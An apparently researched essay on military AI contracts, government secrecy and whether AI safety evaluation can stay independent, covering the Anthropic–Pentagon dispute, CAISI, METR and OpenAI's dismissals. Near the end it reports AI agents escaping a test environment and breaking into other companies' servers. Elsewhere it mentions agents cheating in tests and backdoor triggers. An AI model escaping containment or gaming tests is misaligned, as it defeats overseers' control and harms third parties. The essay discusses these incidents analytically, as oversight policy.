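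Under the majority's reading, any AI developer could count as manipulating a product against its customer, because every developer decides during training what its model will refuse. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant deceptive subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, called the decision troubling for other contractors.

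On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December.

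Meanwhile, the Pentagon was moving its work to other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. In June, Michael said the transition was about two-thirds complete, according to MeriTalk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by 10 September he said it was about 90% complete for classified systems and expected to finish that month. Lin's ruling did not prevent this, because the Pentagon was always free to choose another supplier.

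### How the money compares

The 2025 agreements are small for the companies. Each has a two-year ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon spends all of it. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, and $100 million is about 0.2% of that. The share was larger when OpenAI signed, because its revenue was lower. In the 1960s, by contrast, ARPA was AI's dominant funder.

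The agreements are also small for the Pentagon, at most $400 million a year for all four. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous weapons and related systems for 2026, about 33 times as much. Much of the Pentagon's AI spending has gone to Palantir and Anduril, which specialise in defence work.

But the size of a contract is a poor measure of the government's power over a company. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and the government offered no evidence against this. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly ceiling of the Pentagon agreement. The losses would come largely from other customers, because Hegseth had told defence contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin found the boycott unlawful, and the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld is narrower. Still, refusing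 the Pentagon can put at risk a company's sales to all customers that also sell to the Pentagon.

### What has changed since the Cold War

Companies built the models with private money before the Pentagon bought them, so the state has been much more a customer than a founder. The state did not choose their main problem, which was to build general-purpose models that large numbers of people would pay to use. In that respect, the companies have been more independent than the AI laboratories that ARPA funded in the 1960s. Government staff may now have worse tools than the public. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems, where the official could not build AI agents or connect the model to email.

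The companies also influence the Pentagon. *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026), in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that Silicon Valley companies remade defence contracting and then profited from it. Under the 2025 agreements, companies that sell AI also advise the Pentagon on how to adopt it and on the risks of future models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of interest. Licklider's moves between ARPA and MIT are a Cold War precedent, but ARPA's researchers were not trying to sell it a product.

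State secrecy probably keeps fewer research results from the public than it once did, because the companies had already stopped publishing their most valuable methods. Government rules made IDA wait to teach hidden Markov models, but an AI company with no military contracts would still keep its best training methods from competitors. The 1985 directive NSDD-189 would not change this, since it does not require companies to publish anything.

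The state's secrecy mainly hides how the military uses the models and on what terms, which can leave even the developers uninformed. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude to help identify targets in Iran after Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American air strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know. Unlike the researchers whom the CIA deceived in the 1960s, he knew who his customer was, but he could not find out what the customer had done with his company's product.

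### What has stayed the same

Secret terms still prevent outsiders from checking what companies say about their military work. OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI argues that its safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's were, because its models run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and cleared staff involved. Amodei dismissed the arrangement in an internal memo as largely "safety theater". The two companies were competitors, and the section on oversight that might show who was right is blacked out. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI similar to those it had refused from Anthropic.

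Staff with security clearances are a real but limited safeguard. They can notice misuse that nobody else at the company would see, but if the details are classified, they can discuss it only with other cleared people.

As with Project Maven, wider opposition depended on people knowing about the work. Within days of OpenAI's agreement, a backlash over surveillance led the company and the Pentagon to adjust its wording, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. In both cases, people reacted to facts that the companies or officials had made public. They could not have reacted the same way to the "minimal refusal rates" proposal, which came to light seven months after the February signature.

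The companies also depend on the goodwill of officials, as ARPA's laboratories did. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work while the two prohibitions were in force, and it identified no supply chain risk until negotiations broke down. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer complained of the company's "increasingly hostile posture" and the prospect of new limits, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In his memo recommending the designation, Michael had also held Anthropic's statements to the press against the company. The D.C. Circuit decided that criticism was not the reason for the exclusion, but other contractors may still conclude that disagreeing in private is safer.

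This dependence was mutual for a while, because the Pentagon had relied on one model. Michael called that reliance a mistake, regardless of the dispute. Now that the Pentagon has several suppliers, it can more easily replace a company that refuses its terms, and each company has less power to insist on its own. The Pentagon can steer companies without telling them how to train a model, by choosing among those that want its business. Cold War agencies could steer universities in the same way.

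### China

Some Chinese AI researchers reportedly face travel restrictions, even though some Chinese companies release their models openly. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon after that some DeepSeek employees could not travel freely because the company's parent was holding their passports. Yet DeepSeek had released the weights of its R1 model that January for anyone to download, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Both policies make sense if the aim is to protect methods and future plans, since a person who trained a model can explain much that its weights do not reveal. They also show that a government can restrict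 researchers without keeping their finished work secret. American agencies did the reverse with Bledsoe, who was free to move to Texas while his work on faces stayed largely unpublished.

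## Can safety research stay independent of secret sponsors?

Safety research studies whether AI systems behave as intended, how they could cause serious harm, and how to prevent it. Much of this work depends on things only a company or a state can supply, such as an unreleased model or secret information about weapons. Few safety researchers can therefore avoid sponsors entirely, and their independence depends on what they can do without a sponsor's permission.

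### Four powers

To be independent, safety researchers must be able to choose their questions, examine the system, publish their results, and leave a sponsor without ruining their careers. Many can do only some of these things. An outsider can publish tests of a public model but cannot examine an unreleased one. A government tester with a clearance may have full access to a system but be barred from publishing anything about it. Leonard Adleman could turn down the NSA's money in 1980 without losing support for his research, because another agency eventually paid for it.

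METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, is freer than most safety research groups to stop working with a company. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR says that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. METR could probably survive a break with any one company, but it would lose access to that company's unreleased models. It has assessed some models without company involvement, including DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

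### The American testing centre

The US government's main civilian body for testing AI is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. It is part of NIST, the standards agency. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

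CAISI's access to AI models is much better than its budget. MeriTalk reports that it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give the centre versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that its staff can measure capabilities the safeguards might hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

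The centre has less freedom to choose its research questions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes an official remit that concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The centre also looks for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rival countries' models, and it is supposed to help the United States dominate international standards. These priorities suit a national security agency but leave less room for questions that take longer to answer, such as why a model deceives its developers. The centre has, however, published work on how AI agents cheat in tests.

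The centre has largely lost the power to publish. In June, officials told it to pause its public reports on models while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The pause may not have covered everything, because the centre's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. If the centre published the failures of Chinese models but withheld those of American ones, readers would be misled about which models fail, even if every report were accurate.

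The centre's leaders have had little security either. The White House fired one director within days of the appointment in April. News reports cited in a congressman's letter to the Commerce Department (Khanna, 2026) identify that director as a former Anthropic researcher. The next director resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. That month, President Trump also put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating AI policy.

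Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the centre's duties and that a bigger budget might not give it the authority to do its job. If officials told the centre to stop publishing, it could not cite a legal duty to publish.

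### Other state money

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, publishes research papers and a free software package for testing models. It discloses less about its test results. In May 2024 it reported on five large language models from major developers but identified them only by colours. Its topics overlap with the American centre's, but it also funds outside research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. In July 2025 it announced the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund offering grants of up to £1 million. The backers included the Canadian government's institute, charities, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Having several backers makes a grant recipient less dependent on any one of them, but one backer also makes models that the institute tests.

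The institute's access to American models now depends partly on the US government. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until American officials had reviewed them. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the request was meant to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. This is a plausible precaution, but it makes the only well-funded public tester outside the United States wait for a government whose own centre has stopped publishing.

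DARPA and IARPA have funded safety research more traditionally, through open programmes for universities and companies. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA's Explainable AI programme funded methods for explaining a system's decisions to people. In a 2021 retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but performed better with them only when the task was hard enough. A later programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, funded work on defences against inputs designed to fool a model.

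IARPA's TrojAI programme looked for backdoors hidden in a model during training. For example, a model might recognise every stop sign correctly, but report a speed limit if the sign has a yellow sticker on it. Ordinary testing would almost never reveal this, because the tester would have to guess the trigger. NIST gave the researchers large collections of models, some clean and some tampered with, and scored their detectors on other models that it kept hidden. It published many of the models and the scores.

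| Body | Topics it favours | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; foreign models | Evaluation reports until 2026, very little since |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Similar risks, plus alignment and loss of control | Papers, testing software and selected results |
| DARPA | Explanation and resistance to attack | Mostly papers and software |
| IARPA | Hidden backdoors and weaknesses of language models | Papers, test models and scores |

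The topics in the table fit the sponsors' needs. An army has to worry about an enemy who tampers with its software, while a health department might have spent the same money on studying models that give patients bad advice. But the DARPA and IARPA work was open, so the sponsors shaped the choice of topics through funding, not secrecy. Outsiders can also use the results for other purposes, since a hospital has as much reason as an army to want a model without a backdoor.

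### The framework nobody outside may read

The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made American testing more secret. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners.

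The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework in this system. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the hacking tests but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

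*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that reviewed the White House's framework for evaluating AI models in Washington on 4 August. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers were also attacking the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

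There is good reason to classify the hacking tests themselves, because if they were public, a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn which abilities the NSA considers most dangerous. Those reasons don't apply to rules about how long the government keeps a model, who may see it, or what its testers may say afterwards. Outsiders cannot check these rules, which determine how independent the testers are.

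The companies may not find the framework entirely voluntary either, even though the order rules out a compulsory licence. In June, according to Forlini, the government effectively took two of Anthropic's models off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on the models' security before letting them return. After that, a company will probably hesitate to refuse a request for access.

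The NSA's role brings back an old problem, because the agency both gathers intelligence and defends American systems. A model that is unusually good at finding software flaws could be both a danger to report and a tool the agency wants. The order sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, but for failures of the AI models themselves, it provides only that officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

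### Tests that need secrets

Researchers cannot properly answer some safety questions without classified facts. If a model gives a detailed answer about how to build a nuclear weapon, an ordinary tester can see that it sounds expert, but only someone who knows real weapon designs can tell whether it is right. Most of that knowledge is secret by law, so a company cannot simply hire physicists to write an answer key.

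In 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The agency's specialists questioned Claude to see whether it would reveal dangerous information. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. A student's question about how a reactor works, for example, should be classed as harmless.

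The agency used its secret knowledge to write a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic built the classifier from it. Anthropic did not have to give the agency its users' conversations, because the two tested the classifier on invented ones. The classifier sorted 96% of these correctly in early tests. Anthropic began using it on real traffic to Claude and offered to share the approach with other developers.

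This is a strong case for secret access. The agency turned knowledge that open researchers could not lawfully have into a safeguard, without publishing it. But a score of 96% on invented conversations is weak evidence of how the classifier performs on real ones, in which dangerous requests are extremely rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real danger. Independent researchers could find out how often false alarms occur only if they had the warning signs or a large sample of private conversations.

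It is much easier to justify keeping the facts behind a test secret than hiding whether the model passed. Testers could publish the score and the method without publishing the secret questions. A report could give the number of questions, the share that the model answered dangerously, and whether the model did better when retested after repairs.

### What the Chernobyl operators did not know

The history of the Soviet RBMK reactor, the type that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, shows the danger of hiding failures. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, at first blamed mainly the operators, relying on what Soviet officials told it in 1986. Its 1992 report, INSAG-7, gave much more weight to the reactor's design.

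Two faults mattered most. In an RBMK, the cooling water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer, so in some conditions a small rise in power could boil more water and cause a larger rise. The other fault was in the control rods, which operators lower to slow the reaction. Each had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. If a rod started from its highest position, the graphite moved down first and pushed water out of the bottom of the reactor. For a few seconds, the rod could speed up the reaction there.

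Engineers discovered the control-rod effect in 1983, during tests at a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, the chief designer informed the other RBMK plants and said he would change the design. He did not, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he had recommended. Engineers widely believed the conditions in which the effect mattered would never arise.

There had also been an earlier warning in 1975, when an accident at the Leningrad plant damaged fuel in a reactor of the same type. The staff at Chernobyl did not know what had caused it, because the organisations that ran the plants exchanged so little information. They had a rule about keeping a minimum number of control rods in the reactor, but they did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown itself dangerous.

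On the night of the accident, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods during an electrical test. At 1:23:40 a.m. someone pressed the emergency shutdown button, which sent the rods in together. Power surged within seconds and destroyed the reactor. INSAG-7 concluded that the shutdown may well have been the decisive factor.

Secrecy was only part of this failure. Soviet industry also had weak regulators and strong pressure to produce. The designer did give the plants some information, and he could have fixed the rods without telling the public. But publication would have shown the fault to people with no stake in the design, including foreign engineers, who might have asked why nobody had repaired it. It would also have made it harder to keep the operators uninformed.

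A comparable failure in AI would be easy to miss. Suppose a government tester finds that a model's safeguards stop working in very long conversations, and tells only the developer. The developer decides that few customers have such conversations and puts off fixing the problem. A hospital that later uses the model for week-long tasks would have no way of knowing about the problem. Other developers whose models have the same weakness would not know to look for it.

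A published way around an AI safeguard helps anyone who wants to misuse the model, which gives AI a reason for secrecy that reactors lack. Nobody could have attacked Chernobyl from abroad by reading about its control rods. Software security researchers usually handle this risk by telling the maker first and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days, so the maker has time to fix the flaw but cannot postpone publication indefinitely.

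The AI industry has shown that it can make serious failures public. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Forlini, Anthropic later confirmed that its models had hacked into other companies three times. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the OpenAI case, which could help others who test AI agents learn how such tests can go wrong.

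### What outside evaluators may publish

METR's work with companies shows how a reviewer can use confidential evidence and still write for the public. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, but METR wrote the public report and drew the conclusions.

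METR also checks what a company has cut from its own reports. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether its models might sabotage the company's work, it read both the full text and the public version, and found the cuts justified on balance. In a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) judged the cuts on four criteria, including their scope, and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on private evidence. Readers still could not see the missing text, but they knew that someone outside the company had read it.

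In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have much the same access as employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which offered closer access to four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's embedded assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Assessors publish independently |
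| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Delay | No known right to delay | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Scope | Broad access for six people | A scope agreed with each organisation |

METR's terms at Anthropic look stronger, mainly because its staff can change what they investigate as they learn more. An assessor with a fixed scope has less choice over what to study and may miss the most important evidence. However, OpenAI's arrangement brings in more organisations, and one may notice what another misses. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI could also treat a great deal as confidential, and assessors who want to be invited back may find it hard to refuse a request to delay publication.

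Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound a little better than it is, because a bank cannot legally remove its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

These rights are of little use if employees are afraid to talk to the evaluators. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported that the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had left the company. Another Associated Press report, ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides' accounts.

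On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave few details.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody explained further. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also warned that the company's statements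 about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly.

The public evidence does not show who is right. The researchers may have broken a genuine confidentiality rule, and OpenAI may also have enforced it more strictly because their work was inconvenient. Either way, an employee who hears that a colleague lost his job over how he talked to METR will probably be more careful with METR. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a rule on what staff may tell its assessors, without revealing anything about the three cases.

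The researchers could at least complain in public. If the same information had been classified, they might have faced prosecution for explaining in detail what they had shared and why.

### What would still work behind a classified door

A fixed deadline for review works well for unclassified research. In the voluntary review of cryptography papers, authors could publish even if the NSA objected, so a slow reply could not stop them. A deadline can also force officials to decide whether to classify a paper, but if they classify it, the authors can no longer publish it. A better rule for classified tests would set a date by which the agency must publish an unclassified summary, including how many serious failures it found and how many the developer had fixed. Officials could still write a vague summary, but they could not hide that the test had taken place.

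Outside reviewers with clearances can see the evidence and argue with the people who produced it. They could have helped in the Soviet case if they had been able to ask, a year after the tests at Ignalina, what the designer had changed. But the government grants their clearances and decides what they need to know, so it may withhold later files from a reviewer who causes trouble. Their independence would be safer if they served fixed terms and could appeal to someone outside the agency, as review board members can appeal under President Clinton's rules for secret experiments on people. They could also state publicly, as METR does for Anthropic, whether the secret parts of a report justify its conclusions and whether officials cut too much.

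Mixed funding is the safeguard that works best when research is classified, because it protects the researcher rather than the document. A laboratory that gets a fifth of its money from an intelligence agency can refuse a bad condition, but one that gets nine-tenths may have to close if it refuses. Other funders cannot provide access to the models, though, so the White House's request about the British testers matters because two governments that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes, and neither can hide a failure alone. Outsiders can also test models with downloadable weights, although the versions that armed forces use may behave differently.

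Someone who finds a hidden danger also needs a person they can lawfully tell. Employees and contractors of American intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the intelligence committees in Congress. These channels can work without public disclosure, but only if the committees have the time and expertise to understand a technical warning about AI.

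A California law that took effect in January 2026, SB 53, forbids large AI developers to punish certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. The list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Adding them would protect staff who report such a danger to them, though a state law could not authorise anyone to share classified information.
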